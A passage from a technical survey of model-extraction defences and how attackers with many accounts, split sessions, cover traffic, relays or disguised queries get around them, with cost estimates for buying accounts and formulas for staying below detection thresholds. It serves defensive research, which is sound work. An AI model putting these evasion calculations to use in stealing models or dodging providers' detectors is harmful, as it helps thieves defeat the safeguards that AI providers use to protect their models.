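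$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\bar A_m(x) - F(x)\right)^2\right] = b(x)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{m}.$$

If the true score is 0.70 and the defence adds purely random noise with $\sigma = 0.20$ to each reply, a single reply is typically off by 0.20, the average of 25 replies by 0.04 and the average of 100 by 0.02. If the defence instead always adds 0.10 to this score, every reply is 0.80, and so is the average of 100.

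Whether the attacker needs extra accounts for this depends on how the provider draws the noise. If it draws fresh noise for every reply, one account can ask 25 times. If it draws the noise once for each account and question, repeating the question from one account achieves nothing, and the attacker needs 25 accounts. If the noise depends only on the question, adding accounts won't remove it. *ADAGE* (2025), which protects models that work on graphs, suggests this last option to counter averaging.

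Averaging also takes many queries. An attacker limited to 10,000 queries who sends each input 25 times can cover only 400 inputs. In *ADAGE*'s tests, repeating each query fewer than 200 times hardly improved the copy.

An attacker might try to get around fixed noise by submitting several slightly altered versions of each image and averaging the answers. Chen, Zhu and colleagues tested this attack. The copy scored 80.2% against prediction poisoning and 70.7% against ModelGuard, in both cases about four points lower than without averaging. Averaging therefore mainly threatens defences that add independent random noise.

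### B4B: noise that grows with coverage

Noise strong enough to spoil a stolen copy usually spoils the service for legitimate users too. The B4B paper, which presents a defence for encoders, confirmed this by adding equal noise to everyone's answers. With a standard deviation of 0.1, legitimate users and thieves both lost less than 1% in performance, and with a standard deviation of 10, both lost from 15% to more than 40%. B4B therefore makes the noise depend on how much of the encoder an account's queries have already revealed.

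Customers train small classifiers on the lists of numbers that the encoder returns. A customer with one task, such as reading house numbers, sends similar images, so the answers fall into a small part of the space of possible lists. Someone copying the whole encoder needs answers from all over that space. *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* divides the space into 4,096 buckets, using a hash function that tends to put similar lists into the same bucket, and records the fraction $E$ of buckets that each account's answers have reached. The paper reports that ordinary tasks reached less than 30% of the buckets after 50,000 queries, while images from ImageNet, a large and varied collection, reached about 80% after 100,000.

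The standard deviation of the noise then follows from $E$:

$$\sigma(E) = \lambda\left(e^{\ln(\alpha/\lambda)\, E/\beta} - 1\right).$$

Here $\alpha$ is roughly the penalty the provider wants at coverage $\beta$, and a small $\lambda$ keeps the curve flat near zero. The designers chose $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.8$ and $\lambda = 10^{-6}$. With these values, the noise grows about tenfold for every 13 percentage points of coverage. It is about 0.0002 at 30% coverage, 0.03 at 60% and 1 at 80%. The accuracy of the customers' classifiers fell to chance at a noise level of about 0.5, which corresponds to 76% coverage.

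An attacker could stay on the flat part of this curve by giving each account a small share of the images. B4B therefore also transforms each account's answers differently, for example by shuffling the numbers or applying a random linear map and shift. Customers lose little accuracy, because they train on the transformed numbers. On the ten-class photograph task, their accuracy fell from 90.4% to 90.2%.

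The designers tested attackers with up to six accounts, each of which used 10,000 queries on shared images to learn the conversion between accounts. The table shows the accuracy achieved with the stolen encoders on the same photograph task.

| Defence | Accounts and queries | Accuracy with the stolen encoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 × 100,000 | 68.1% |
| B4B | 1 × 50,000 | 35.7% |
| B4B | 1 × 100,000 | 12.0% |
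| B4B | 2 × 50,000 | 39.6% |
| B4B | 3 × 33,300 | 33.9% |
| B4B | 4 × 25,000 | 34.0% |
| B4B | 5 × 20,000 | 32.7% |
| B4B | 6 × 16,700 | 26.6% |

A second account raised the accuracy from 12.0% to 39.6% for the same number of queries, still far below the 68.1% that the attacker got without a defence. Accuracy then generally fell as the number of accounts rose. The designers conclude that adding more accounts makes extraction impractical, and that ten accounts would leave no usable data.

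That conclusion depends on holding the total at 100,000 queries. If $N$ accounts send $q$ queries each and share the same $o$ images for the conversion, the attacker learns about

$$Nq - (N-1)\,o$$

different images. With 100,000 queries in total and $o = 10{,}000$, six accounts cover 50,000 images and ten accounts cover only the 10,000 shared ones. But if each of the ten accounts could send 50,000 queries, as in the two-account test, they would cover 410,000. The table shows that dividing a fixed budget more finely hurts the attacker. It does not show what happens when each new account brings its own budget, which is the usual reason for opening one. The conversion would still introduce errors, but they need not build up, because the attacker can convert every account's answers directly to the form that the first account receives.

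### How many accounts D-ADD would require

D-ADD also keeps a history for each account, but a very short one of 16 or 32 queries in its main tests. It sorts an account's recent images by the class that the model assigned to them and compares each group with the training images of that class. If the account's window contains $N$ images, of which $|X_c|$ fall into class $c$, the score is

$$\mathrm{MS} = \sum_{c} \frac{|X_c|}{N}\, d_c ,$$

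where $d_c$ measures how far the two groups differ in their average features and in how those features vary. Above a threshold, D-ADD returns a random label. Averaging is no use against this, because a label drawn at random carries no information about the image.

Against an attacker with one account, the defence cut the accuracy of copies of the ten-class photograph model from 87.1% to 12.4%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. None of the five protected models lost more than 0.4 percentage points of accuracy.

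*D-ADD* acknowledges that an attacker could spread the queries over several accounts, but argues that the short window makes this costly. It puts the number of queries needed for a good copy at 6 million for KnockoffNets, the attack with ordinary images, and 20 million for attacks that generate all their inputs. With a window of 64 or less, it says, the attacker would need "thousands of accounts". But if each account is useful for one window of queries, dividing these totals by 64 gives 93,750 and 312,500 accounts, far more than thousands.

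The 6 million figure does not match the paper's experiments, however. Its KnockoffNets attacks used 15,620 to 60,000 queries, and most produced good copies when there was no defence. With a window of 64, these attacks would need only about 240 to 940 accounts. With the shorter windows the designers used, they would need about 490 to 3,750, so "thousands" is a fair estimate for the larger attacks.

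These account counts may be somewhat low. D-ADD fills each new account's window with training images, which the attacker's queries gradually replace, and the score may cross the threshold before the queries have replaced all the training images. Even so, the reseller network that Anthropic reported had more than 20,000 accounts at once, several times as many as the largest of these tests would require.

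### Charging for each answer

Instead of altering the answers, a provider can require customers to do more computation to get them. Dziedzic, Kaleem and colleagues proposed this in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022). The customer's computer has to solve a puzzle before receiving an answer, and the puzzle is harder for queries that reveal more about the model's training data. Dziedzic and colleagues argue that fake accounts do not help an attacker, who still has to solve the puzzles for every account.

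The argument is sound if the price depends only on the query. The total is then the sum of the prices of all the queries, however the attacker divides them, although many computers can solve the puzzles in parallel and finish sooner. It fails if the price rises with the history of an account, and Chen, Zhu and colleagues describe the scheme as one in which the time per query increases as the number of queries grows. Suppose the $n$-th query from an account costs $cn$. Then $K$ queries from one account cost about $cK^2/2$, whereas $N$ accounts that share them equally pay

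$$N \cdot \frac{c\,(K/N)^2}{2} = \frac{cK^2}{2N}.$$

For 10,000 queries, an attacker with 100 accounts would pay about a hundredth as much as an attacker with one.

A price that rises with use spares small customers, but it also gives an attacker an incentive to pose as many of them. A price based on the query alone removes that incentive, but it distinguishes attackers from customers only if their queries differ. Dziedzic and colleagues found that the privacy cost varied little among queries resembling the training data, so an attacker with realistic inputs would probably pay about as much per answer as an honest customer.

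### QUEEN and Model-Guardian

Schwarzer and colleagues list QUEEN, Model-Guardian and PRADA as defences that look for anomalous patterns client by client, but this is only partly true of the first two.

QUEEN places each query on a two-dimensional map, where images of the same class form a cluster. Queries near the centre of a cluster are the most useful for training a copy, so QUEEN treats the area around the centre as sensitive. It tracks how much of that area each user's queries have covered. When the total passes a threshold (20% in the main tests), QUEEN returns answers meant to make the copy worse.

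It constructs those answers by estimating what the attacker's half-trained copy would say, using models that the provider has trained for the purpose. Let $\hat y$ be the true scores and $\hat y'$ the estimated scores of the copy. QUEEN aims to return

$$\tilde y = 2\hat y' - \hat y .$$

With the usual training loss, the correction to a copy is proportional to the gap between the answer it receives and its own scores. With QUEEN's answer, that gap is $\tilde y - \hat y' = -(\hat y - \hat y')$, the opposite of the correction the true answer would give. If the true score for "cat" is 0.9 and the copy gives 0.6, QUEEN returns 0.3, which pushes the copy away from 0.9 as strongly as the true score would have pushed it towards 0.9. The formula can produce invalid scores, such as negative ones, so in practice QUEEN looks for valid scores that push the copy in nearly the same direction.

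This part of the defence does make the single-client assumption, because several accounts can each stay below the threshold. Dividing the sensitive area among $N$ accounts has much the same effect as multiplying the threshold by $N$. When Chen, Zhu and colleagues raised the threshold in an attack with 50,000 queries, the copy became more accurate, until increases beyond 50% made no further difference. With the threshold at 20%, three accounts dividing the area might therefore have avoided the reversed answers altogether.

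QUEEN shifts the internal features of queries outside the sensitive area towards the most distant class, stopping just before the label changes. It does this regardless of what the account has asked before, so splitting the attack across accounts has no effect on this step. Chen, Zhu and colleagues consider attackers with multiple accounts, but leave them to separate defences that check IP addresses, and add that a widely distributed attack would cost much more.

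Model-Guardian is further still from the description by Schwarzer and colleagues. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Guardian*, designed it against attackers who have no real images and must generate their own. Generated images contain small, unnatural traces, and three detectors look for these in each query separately. If any of them finds some, Model-Guardian flattens the scores. It adds the same number $r$ to the scores of all $k$ classes and rescales them to sum to one:

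$$p_i'' = \frac{p_i + r}{1 + kr}.$$

With ten classes and $r = 0.5$, a score of 0.90 becomes 0.23, and one of 0.01 becomes 0.085. The order of the classes stays the same, so a customer whose image Model-Guardian wrongly flags still gets the right label. The change is deterministic, so an attacker gains nothing by averaging repeated answers, but one who knew $r$ could reverse the formula.

Model-Guardian's cut-off does count per user. Once a user has sent 50,000 queries, Model-Guardian ends the service if it has flagged more than half of them. In the tests, the cut-off seems to have contributed more than the altered scores did. Against the DFME attack, with a budget of 20 million queries, the complete defence reduced a copy's accuracy from 88.1% to 11.8%. Without the altered scores, the defence reduced it to 15.2%, while the altered scores alone reduced it only to 53.5%.

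An attacker could divide 20 million queries among just over 400 accounts without any account reaching the cut-off. The detectors would still recognise the generated images, so the copy would probably end up closer to 53.5% than to 88.1%. To avoid the detectors as well, the attacker would need real photographs, which Model-Guardian assumes the attacker doesn't have.

### Linking the randomness of different accounts

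In a summary of related work, Khilar says two newer kinds of defence, seeded generation and honeypots, "avoid detection altogether". That description fits seeded generation much better than honeypots.

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a form of seeded generation designed to counter attackers with many accounts. A generative model makes random choices as it writes a text or draws an image, and a number called a seed determines those choices. Normally every request gets a new seed. Under this defence, the provider sorts questions into buckets by meaning and counts how many each account has asked in each bucket. It then uses a secret key to derive the seed from the bucket and the count.

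An account never gets the same seed twice, so its owner sees the same variety and quality of answers as before. But two accounts that each ask their first question in a bucket get the same seed. Identical questions then get identical answers, and similar questions tend to get similar ones. In the averaging example, by contrast, noise was independent across accounts, so more accounts gave more information.

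Diao and colleagues first analyse a simplified case without questions, in which $K$ accounts each request $T$ samples. The attacker receives $KT$ samples, but only $T$ are distinct, so the usual bound on the gap between a copy's performance in training and on new data shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ instead of $1/\sqrt{KT}$. With 50 accounts, the bound is about seven times as large as without the defence. The effect is weaker with real questions, and it weakens further as the attacker's questions spread over more buckets.

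In tests on language models, a large model answered ten differently worded versions of each problem, and smaller models were then trained on its answers. Versions in the same bucket received the same seed only 70% of the time, to imitate errors in sorting the questions.

| Test | Student model | Before training | Ordinary answers | Linked answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% |
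| School mathematics (GSM8K) | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% |

Despite the defence, the students made between 56% and 81% of the gains in these skills that they made from ordinary answers.

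The defence also does nothing against an attacker with one account, who receives ordinary answers. Diao and colleagues reason that such an attacker would have to send queries so fast that existing detectors and limits would catch them. The defence therefore complements per-account detectors, which rely on the attacker using one account. It still depends on account identities, because the provider has to keep separate counts for each account.

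The attacker can adapt by sending all versions of a question from the same account, where they get different seeds. Diao and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that the attacker would first have to work out how the provider sorts questions. The defence would also affect some honest users. Classmates who ask the model the same homework question from their own accounts would get more similar answers than before, which hardly matters to any one of them. It would matter to researchers who use many accounts to study how a model's answers vary, and Diao and colleagues suggest giving such users separate access.

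### Honeypots

In computer security, a honeypot is a decoy that wastes an intruder's effort. Dai and Dong built one for language models from true information of little use. Their medical version contains 1,500 entries on subjects such as humoral pathology, the old theory that disease comes from an imbalance of bodily fluids. When a session looks suspicious, the defence adds a sentence mentioning one of these subjects to each answer, instead of blocking anyone. If an attacker's software picks out new terms from each answer and asks about them next, it will follow the hint, and every entry leads to three more.

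With 500 queries on medicine, the copy gave the same answer as the original on 54.1% of test questions, compared with 62.3% without the defence. Across five tests in medicine, finance and law, the defence lowered average agreement from 44.0% to 37.8%. None of 8,242 ordinary test questions triggered the hints.

This defence does involve detection. It gives the query at position $t$ in a session a suspicion score,

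$$s_t = 0.20 + 0.15\,L_t + 0.15\,W_t + \min\left(0.35,\; 0.7\,\frac{t+1}{B}\right),$$

and starts adding hints when the score passes 0.6. $L_t$ is 1 if the query is long, $W_t$ is 1 if it contains words such as "define" or "explain", and $B$ is the attacker's total budget, here 500 queries. The last term grows during a session and starts again from zero in the next.

Dai and Dong tested an attacker who disguises the 500 queries and also divides them among several sessions. When all the queries came in one session, the defence reduced agreement by 5.6 percentage points. The reduction fell to 2.5 points with ten sessions and 1.1 with twenty. The last figure has a standard deviation of 1.4, so it is hard to distinguish from no effect. The defence also had almost no effect on an attacker who asked ordinary-looking questions and ignored the hints.

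Splitting may work even better than these figures suggest. To show that honest users are safe, Dai and Dong calculate that the score cannot exceed 0.57 in a session of 50 queries, but the same limit must apply to an attacker's session. Under the published formula, no session could trigger the hints before about its seventieth query. This conflicts with their report that the hints started after five queries in the main test and after 22 in sessions of only 25 queries. If the formula is right, an attacker could avoid the hints completely by keeping every session short.

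Without the detector, the defence still reduced agreement by 3.9 points, and this part of it does not depend on who is asking. For split sessions, Dai and Dong suggest adding up suspicion across sessions or over a whole account. Tracking the whole account would stop an attacker who opens twenty sessions from one account, but not one who opens twenty accounts.

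## Other threat models, and what can be proved under each

A designer who gives up the single-client assumption has to assume some other limit on the attacker. An attacker with no limit on accounts, money or realistic queries could imitate a provider's whole customer base, and nobody could prove that any defence works against such an attacker. The table lists five threat models that researchers have used or described.

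| Threat model | What the attacker has | What the defender sees | Who proposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colluding accounts under a shared log | A limited number of accounts that pool their answers | Every query, with the account that sent it | Kesarwani and colleagues; Rashid and Such; *FDINet* |
| Identities that each cost something | A budget for buying accounts and replacing banned ones | Each account's history, with the power to ban it | Chen and colleagues; Zhang, Chen and Wagner |
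| Unlimited identities with cover traffic | As many accounts as needed, and ordinary queries to mix with the attack | All queries together, with no reliable link between accounts | Schwarzer and colleagues; Khilar |
| Relays of real users | Requests from real people, forwarded through the attacker's accounts | Genuine requests under the wrong names | Khilar, following reports by Anthropic |
| One attacker using several providers | Accounts at several services, or several routes to one model | Only the queries that reach its own log | Khilar mentions it, citing a US government advisory, but does not model it |

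Most of the results below concern a defender who sees only the queries. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026), a benchmark of extraction defences, puts PRADA and SEAT in this group and notes that such detectors cannot use the model's answers, the attacker's training procedure or the finished copy. An attacker therefore only has to make the queries look ordinary to evade them.

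### The attacker's bill

As with rate limits, an attacker who needs $K$ answers within $t$ days, at $r$ answers per account per day, has to keep $N = K/(rt)$ accounts open. If the provider bans a fraction $b$ of them each day and the attacker replaces every one, the attacker buys about $N(1 + bt)$ accounts in all. With a price of $c$ per account and a fee of $f$ per query, the bill is

$$\text{bill} = c\,\frac{K}{r}\left(\frac{1}{t} + b\right) + fK .$$

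In the earlier example of 10,000 answers at 100 a day per account, ten accounts could finish in ten days. A daily ban rate of 10% raises the number of accounts needed to 20, and a rate of 50% raises it to 60. Taking longer reduces the $1/t$ term but not the ban term. Over 100 days at the 10% rate, the attacker still buys about 11 accounts, although only one is open at a time.

Researchers have measured part of $c$. Most online platforms ask a new user to enter a code sent by text message, and vendors with banks of SIM cards sell the use of their numbers for this. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI) tracks these vendors' prices. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices per verification for the year to July 2025: $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08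 in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and photo ID rules.

At those prices, the account counts from earlier sections translate into the following sums.

| Source of the count | Accounts | At the US price | At the Japanese price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing one model protected by SEAT, at most | 65 | $17 | $320 |
| Chen and colleagues' best attack on their own detector | 97 | $25 | $478 |
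| A flawless detector that bans after 100 answers, for 10,000 answers | 100 | $26 | $493 |
| The largest attack run against D-ADD, with its shortest window | 3,750 | $975 | $18,488 |
| D-ADD's own estimate of 20 million queries, with a window of 64 | 312,500 | $81,250 | $1.5 million |

An attacker would normally pay the lower price, because most services accept phone numbers from many countries. The phone checks for the first three rows would cost about as much as a cheap dinner for two.

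These sums leave out failed verifications and the working payment method that a paid account needs. When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, it succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% of the time with another. If the vendor does not refund failures, a 21% success rate raises the expected cost of a successful verification from $0.26 to $1.24. The averages also cover hundreds of platforms, so they are not prices for AI services, although COTSI's *Methodology* lists OpenAI among the services for which vendors sell verifications.

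Accounts with a history or a verified owner cost more. *SecuritySnack*, a survey of account sellers by the security company DomainTools, found one seller asking between £5 and €300 for Google advertising accounts with elevated trust. At €300 each, the 100 accounts in the third row would cost €30,000. Another seller offered TikTok accounts that had already passed China's real-name registration.

The ban term may not apply to the attacker. IT之家's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* report, says that some black-market sellers of access to AI models replace banned accounts for free. The seller then bears the risk of bans and includes it in the price. Google's researchers found discounts of up to 97%, which would reduce a $200 monthly subscription to $6. Some of the accounts are stolen, in which case the legitimate owner may pay for the attacker's queries,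 and the account may already have a history of honest use.

This threat model gives a provider a lower bound on the attacker's costs only if the account count is a lower bound. The counts for SEAT and for Chen and colleagues' detector come from attacks that researchers tried, so a better attack could need fewer accounts. A provider also cannot simply raise $c$ until extraction is unprofitable, because honest customers would have to pay it too. If a copy is worth $100,000 and takes 100 accounts, each account would have to cost $1,000.

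### Douceur's result and the identity authority

Prices limit the attacker only while accounts stay scarce. Douceur argues that keeping identities scarce requires a trusted authority. He starts with a participant who wants to check that two newcomers are distinct. Without such an authority, the participant can only set them a task that one machine could not do for both, such as replying within a short time, storing a large amount of incompressible data, or solving a computational puzzle.

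He proves four short lemmas about such checks. The first is that an attacker with $\rho$ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can present at least $\lfloor\rho\rfloor$ identities. If a provider sets a puzzle that an old phone can solve in the time allowed, a server fifty times as fast can pass as fifty phones. Making the puzzle harder would shut out the phones before it stopped the server.

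By the second lemma, testing newcomers one at a time does not limit the number of identities an attacker can create. Public services can hardly test them any other way, because they open accounts at all hours. But the proof assumes that the attacker can reuse the same resource in each test, which is true of computing speed and bandwidth but not of money. A non-refundable fee per account therefore limits the number of identities to the attacker's budget divided by the fee, which brings us back to the bill discussed above.

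The other two lemmas concern newcomers whom existing members vouch for, as in an invitation scheme. If a newcomer needs $q$ vouchers, a group of cheats that controls $q$ accepted identities can use them to vouch for any number of others. If the honest members do their checking at different times, even a single weak cheat can pass as $\lfloor |C|/q \rfloor$ identities, where $|C|$ is the number of honest members. With 1,000 honest members and ten vouchers required per newcomer, that makes 100 false identities.

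*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* credits Douceur with proving that only certification by a trusted authority could eliminate Sybil attacks completely, but objects that he gives no way to ensure that each participant gets only one certificate. The survey says that in practice this requires manual or in-person checks, and that the authority must also discover and revoke lost or stolen identities.

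AI companies have started to use authorities of this kind. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* reports that Anthropic requires selected users to provide a government-issued identity document, which the company Persona Identities checks. But ChinaTalk's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, which describes the trade in access to blocked American models, found that every new control, from phone checks to live biometric checks, had led to a business in evading it.

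Even if a perfect authority certified that a hundred accounts belong to a hundred people, those people could all be working for the same attacker. A legitimate company may also need many accounts or keys for its staff and software, so a strict rule of one identity per customer would not suit the business.

### When ordinary users look like the attack

Khilar assumes that identity checks have failed. The provider can pool queries from all accounts but has no payment, device or network data to link the accounts. It can only look for groups of accounts whose queries are unusually alike, and ordinary customers form such groups too. If a detector gives every group a score, what Khilar calls the benign-coordination barrier is the score that the highest-scoring legitimate group exceeds in only 1% of weeks, or whatever false-alarm rate the provider has chosen. The detector catches an attack only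 if the attack scores above this barrier.

His propositions apply standard arguments from statistics to this situation. The simplest concerns a legitimate group that behaves exactly like the attackers. Suppose such a group appears in any given week with probability $p$, and the provider's test raises a false alarm in at most a share $a$ of attack-free weeks. Then

$$\Pr(\text{the test catches the attack}) \le \frac{a}{p}.$$

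With $a = 1\%$ and $p = 10\%$, the test catches the attack at most 10% of the time. In 1,000 weeks without an attack, the group, say a class with the same homework, is active in about 100, and the test may raise no more than about ten alarms. Even if all ten fall in weeks when the class is active, the test raises an alarm in only one in ten of those weeks. It detects the attackers equally often, because their queries look the same as the class's. If the class were active in less than 1% of weeks, the formula would give more than 100% and so set no limit.

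The proof assumes that the attackers' queries follow the same joint distribution as the group's, including how the accounts relate to one another, and that the group appears independently of everything else that week. A real campaign may differ in how long it lasts. If the class appears independently each week, the chance of seeing it four weeks in a row is one in 10,000, so the formula no longer sets a limit for a test over four-week periods. A company that tests a model every week from ten accounts is harder to rule out, because it persists as a campaign does.

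Legitimate groups also make an attack harder to detect when none matches it exactly. If their scores are independent and an average week contains $\nu$ of them, then at a false-alarm rate of $a$ the attack must outscore all but a fraction of about $a/\nu$ to be detected. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, that means beating 99% of groups when there is one a week and 99.99% when there are a hundred. The independence assumption did not hold in Khilar's data for his main score, whose threshold stayed level as the number of accounts grew, so he uses this proposition only as a rough guide.

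### Cover traffic and time

Schwarzer and colleagues' most capable attacker also faces a provider that pools all queries, and mixes attack queries with ordinary ones as cover. If a share $\lambda$ of the traffic is cover, an attacker who needs $K$ useful answers must send $K/(1-\lambda)$ queries. In their example of 99% cover, 10,000 useful answers take a million queries, so cover traffic can be expensive even when accounts are free. Schwarzer and colleagues argue that a statistical test can then no longer reject the hypothesis that the traffic is benign, and that a provider who tightened the threshold would block legitimate users.

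Whether cover traffic can hide an attack depends on what the detector measures. *Fraternal Twins* (2017) tested cover traffic against a detector for decision trees that looks for queries close to the tree's decision boundaries. An attacker who sent 40 cover queries for every attack query, and knew 10% of the training data, still could not extract the whole tree. Repeating one well-chosen cover query did not help, because it affected only one leaf. However, the test used a very simple kind of model, and the attacker had only partial knowledge of what normal queries looked like.

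The argument also assumes that the defender looks once. Khilar's third proposition covers a defender who keeps watching. If the weekly scores are independent and the campaign continues, the best possible test needs on average about

$$\frac{\ln(1/a)}{D}\ \text{weeks},$$

where $D$ is the relative entropy between weeks with and without the campaign, a measure of how much evidence one attacked week provides. If the scores follow a bell curve and the campaign raises their average by $\delta$ standard deviations, $D$ equals $\delta^2/2$. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a shift of one standard deviation takes about nine weeks to detect and a shift of half that takes about 37. Halving the difference quadruples the time, but detection still comes eventually as long as some difference remains.

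The formula assumes a test based on the exact distributions of scores with and without an attack. A provider knows neither exactly, so Khilar suggests a version that compares each week with past ones and accumulates the evidence. This keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%, but limits how much one week can count. With 320 past observations, a week can add at most 2.24 towards the 4.6 needed for an alarm, so even a blatant campaign takes at least three weeks to detect, and an attacker could finish within that time. Ordinary traffic also drifts, and an attacker who starts slowly can get the attack into the provider's record of normal traffic, which badly weakened Khilar's own detectors.

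### About 51 queries, or about 14 accounts

How much can an attacker take without being noticed? Khilar divides queries into those useful for the attacker's purpose, such as mathematics problems, and the rest. Let $u$ be the share of useful queries in ordinary traffic and $v$ the larger share that the attacker wants. The attack that is hardest to detect takes its queries from what real users already ask, with the same variety inside each of the two groups, and changes only the proportion between them. Each query then gives the defender

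$$d(v\,\|\,u) = v\ln\frac{v}{u} + (1-v)\ln\frac{1-v}{1-u}$$

units of evidence on average, and an alarm at the 1% level again takes about 4.6 units.

In the chat records that Khilar used, $u$ was 1.48%. If half of the attacker's queries are useful, an ideal monitor that already knows which accounts to watch needs only three or four queries. If the attacker raises the share just to 2%, the same monitor needs about 5,500. For small increases like this, the number of useful queries that an attacker can add to $n$ queries before the evidence reaches the alarm level is

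$$m \approx \sqrt{2u(1-u)\,n\,\ln(1/a)} .$$

Khilar's simulated attackers sent 1,640 queries a week, or 19,680 in twelve weeks, which gives $m \approx 51$. At the ordinary rate, that many queries would include about 291 useful ones, and adding $m$ brings the attacker's total to about 342. That is well short of the 1,000 that his small model needed for a gain of 7.5 points.

The limit applies to a given amount of traffic, though, and an attacker can send more. By the same formula, collecting 10,000 useful answers takes about 656,000 queries. The 50 accounts in Khilar's simulations would need almost eight years to send that many. At the same rate per account, the 20,000 accounts that Anthropic's reseller network ran at once would need a week. The attacker would have to pay for all those queries and find enough realistic ones.

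The formula also shows how much judging accounts separately weakens the defence. Suppose 50 accounts share the 19,680 queries and the provider runs the ideal test on each account alone. Each account can then add about seven useful queries unnoticed, for a total of about 360 instead of 51. The approximation is rough for such small numbers, but the number of useful queries the attacker can add unnoticed grows roughly with the square root of the number of accounts judged separately.

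Real providers fall short of the ideal monitor in an obvious respect, because they do not know which accounts to watch. Khilar's other bound drops that assumption. Here the monitor can tell what type of user each account is but not which accounts collude, and every colluding account poses as one of the users who regularly ask useful questions. If such users make up a share $g$ of $A$ accounts, the number of impostors that can escape notice for $w$ weeks is about

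$$\sqrt{\frac{2Ag\,\ln(1/a)}{w(1-g)}} .$$

In the chat records, $g$ was 0.25%. Among 100,000 accounts over twelve weeks, this gives about 14 impostors. There would be about 250 genuine users of that type, and chance alone would move their number up or down by about 16 in a typical week. That variation would hide 14 extra accounts for a week or two, but not for three months.

This bound assumes that the number of genuine users varies only by chance. An exam season that brought in 50 more genuine users would hide the impostors much longer. The number of unnoticed accounts also grows with the size of the service, to about 44 among a million. Even 14 unnoticed accounts would send more than 5,000 queries in twelve weeks if each sent 33 a week, like the accounts in Khilar's simulations. Since they pose as people who regularly ask useful questions, they could collect far more useful answers than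 the first bound allows.

### Relays and several providers

In both bounds, the attacker has to find or write queries that resemble those of real users. A relay receives such queries from its paying customers and can keep the answers. ChinaTalk reports that relay logs may already be traded for purposes that include model training.

Khilar's first proposition covers this case. Real users who behave like a relay's customers are present every week, so $p$ is close to 100%. A test with a 1% false-alarm rate therefore catches the relay in only about 1% of weeks, which is no better than raising alarms at random.

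That holds only if the relay's accounts send queries in the same pattern as ordinary accounts. A relay that mixes many customers' conversations in one account, or forwards only the most valuable requests, may produce a different pattern. Khilar did not simulate a relay and calls doing so the most important open experiment.

He also proposes a more active test. The provider slows down a suspected group in randomly chosen weeks and checks whether traffic from other accounts rises in those weeks, as it would if an operator were moving the work. If the provider picks six weeks out of twelve, there are 924 possible schedules. If the accounts are unrelated, the rest of the traffic has only a 1 in 924 chance of matching the real schedule better than all the others. The provider draws the schedule itself, so this probability does not depend on past traffic that an attacker may have manipulated.

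The proof assumes that if accounts are unrelated, slowing one group does not change the others' traffic. A legitimate team with backup accounts violates this assumption and looks like an attacker, as happened in Khilar's simulations. An attacker can escape the test by moving the work to a different company, because none of it reappears in the first company's log.

The same gap affects every method that pools queries from only one provider. Several companies can offer access to the same model, such as its maker and a cloud company, and each may see only its own traffic. If four companies each ran Khilar's ideal test on a quarter of the 19,680 queries, the attacker could add about 103 useful queries instead of 51. A shared log solves the problem of separate accounts within one company, but an attacker can still split queries between companies unless they share data about their customers.

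### Covert learning

Other research assumes the attacker has only one account and asks whether the queries themselves can hide what the attacker learns. Canetti and Karchmer (2021), in *Covert Learning*, imagine a biologist who has to run all her experiments in public but wants to be the only person to learn from them. They require that the learner end up with a good model and that an observer who sees every query and answer learn nothing beyond what they would from a set of random examples.

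The method relies on a problem called Learning Parity with Noise (LPN). A parity function $f$ takes a string of bits and outputs whether the number of ones in certain secret positions is odd or even. Anyone can work out the positions from enough random examples if all the answers are correct. If some answers are wrong at random, nobody knows an efficient way to do it, and cryptographers assume none exists.

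The learner uses this to disguise a query $q$. She first asks about random inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and keeps the answers. Then she chooses secret bits $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and a string $e$ that contains only a few ones, and sends

$$\tilde q = q \oplus s_1x_1 \oplus \dots \oplus s_nx_n \oplus e ,$$

where $\oplus$ adds bits without carrying. To anyone who does not know the secret bits, $\tilde q$ looks completely random if LPN is hard. But a parity function turns sums into sums, so the answer is

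$$f(\tilde q) = f(q) \oplus s_1f(x_1) \oplus \dots \oplus s_nf(x_n) \oplus f(e).$$

The learner knows all the middle terms and can remove them, leaving the answer she wanted with some errors from $f(e)$ that the algorithm can tolerate. Canetti and Karchmer extend the technique to decision trees of moderate size, under a stronger version of the LPN assumption, and note that an extractor could use it to get around defences that monitor queries.

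*Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023) proves a limit on all efficient defences that work by analysing queries. It calls a defence complete if honest clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches extractors before they succeed. No efficient defence of this kind can be both for models that a moderate-sized decision tree can represent, unless learning parity with noise (LPN) is easier than cryptographers believe. The attack needs only one account, so the result would hold even if the single-client assumption were true, and pooling all clients' queries would not help.

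A real service differs from this setting in ways that favour the defender. The disguised queries look like random strings of bits, which may go unnoticed on a service whose inputs are lists of independent yes-or-no features. On a service that classifies photographs, they would look like static, and a simple filter could reject them. The 2023 paper extends the attack to some other distributions, but only ones in which the features vary independently and the model depends on very few of them. The theorem also does not cover defences that do more than watch queries, such as checking identities or charging for accounts.

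Canetti and Karchmer consider an observer who also alters the answers. A learner who has some reliable examples of her own can hide test queries among the real ones, and will then either notice the tampering or still obtain a good model. If she notices, she may have to give up, which would serve the provider's purpose.

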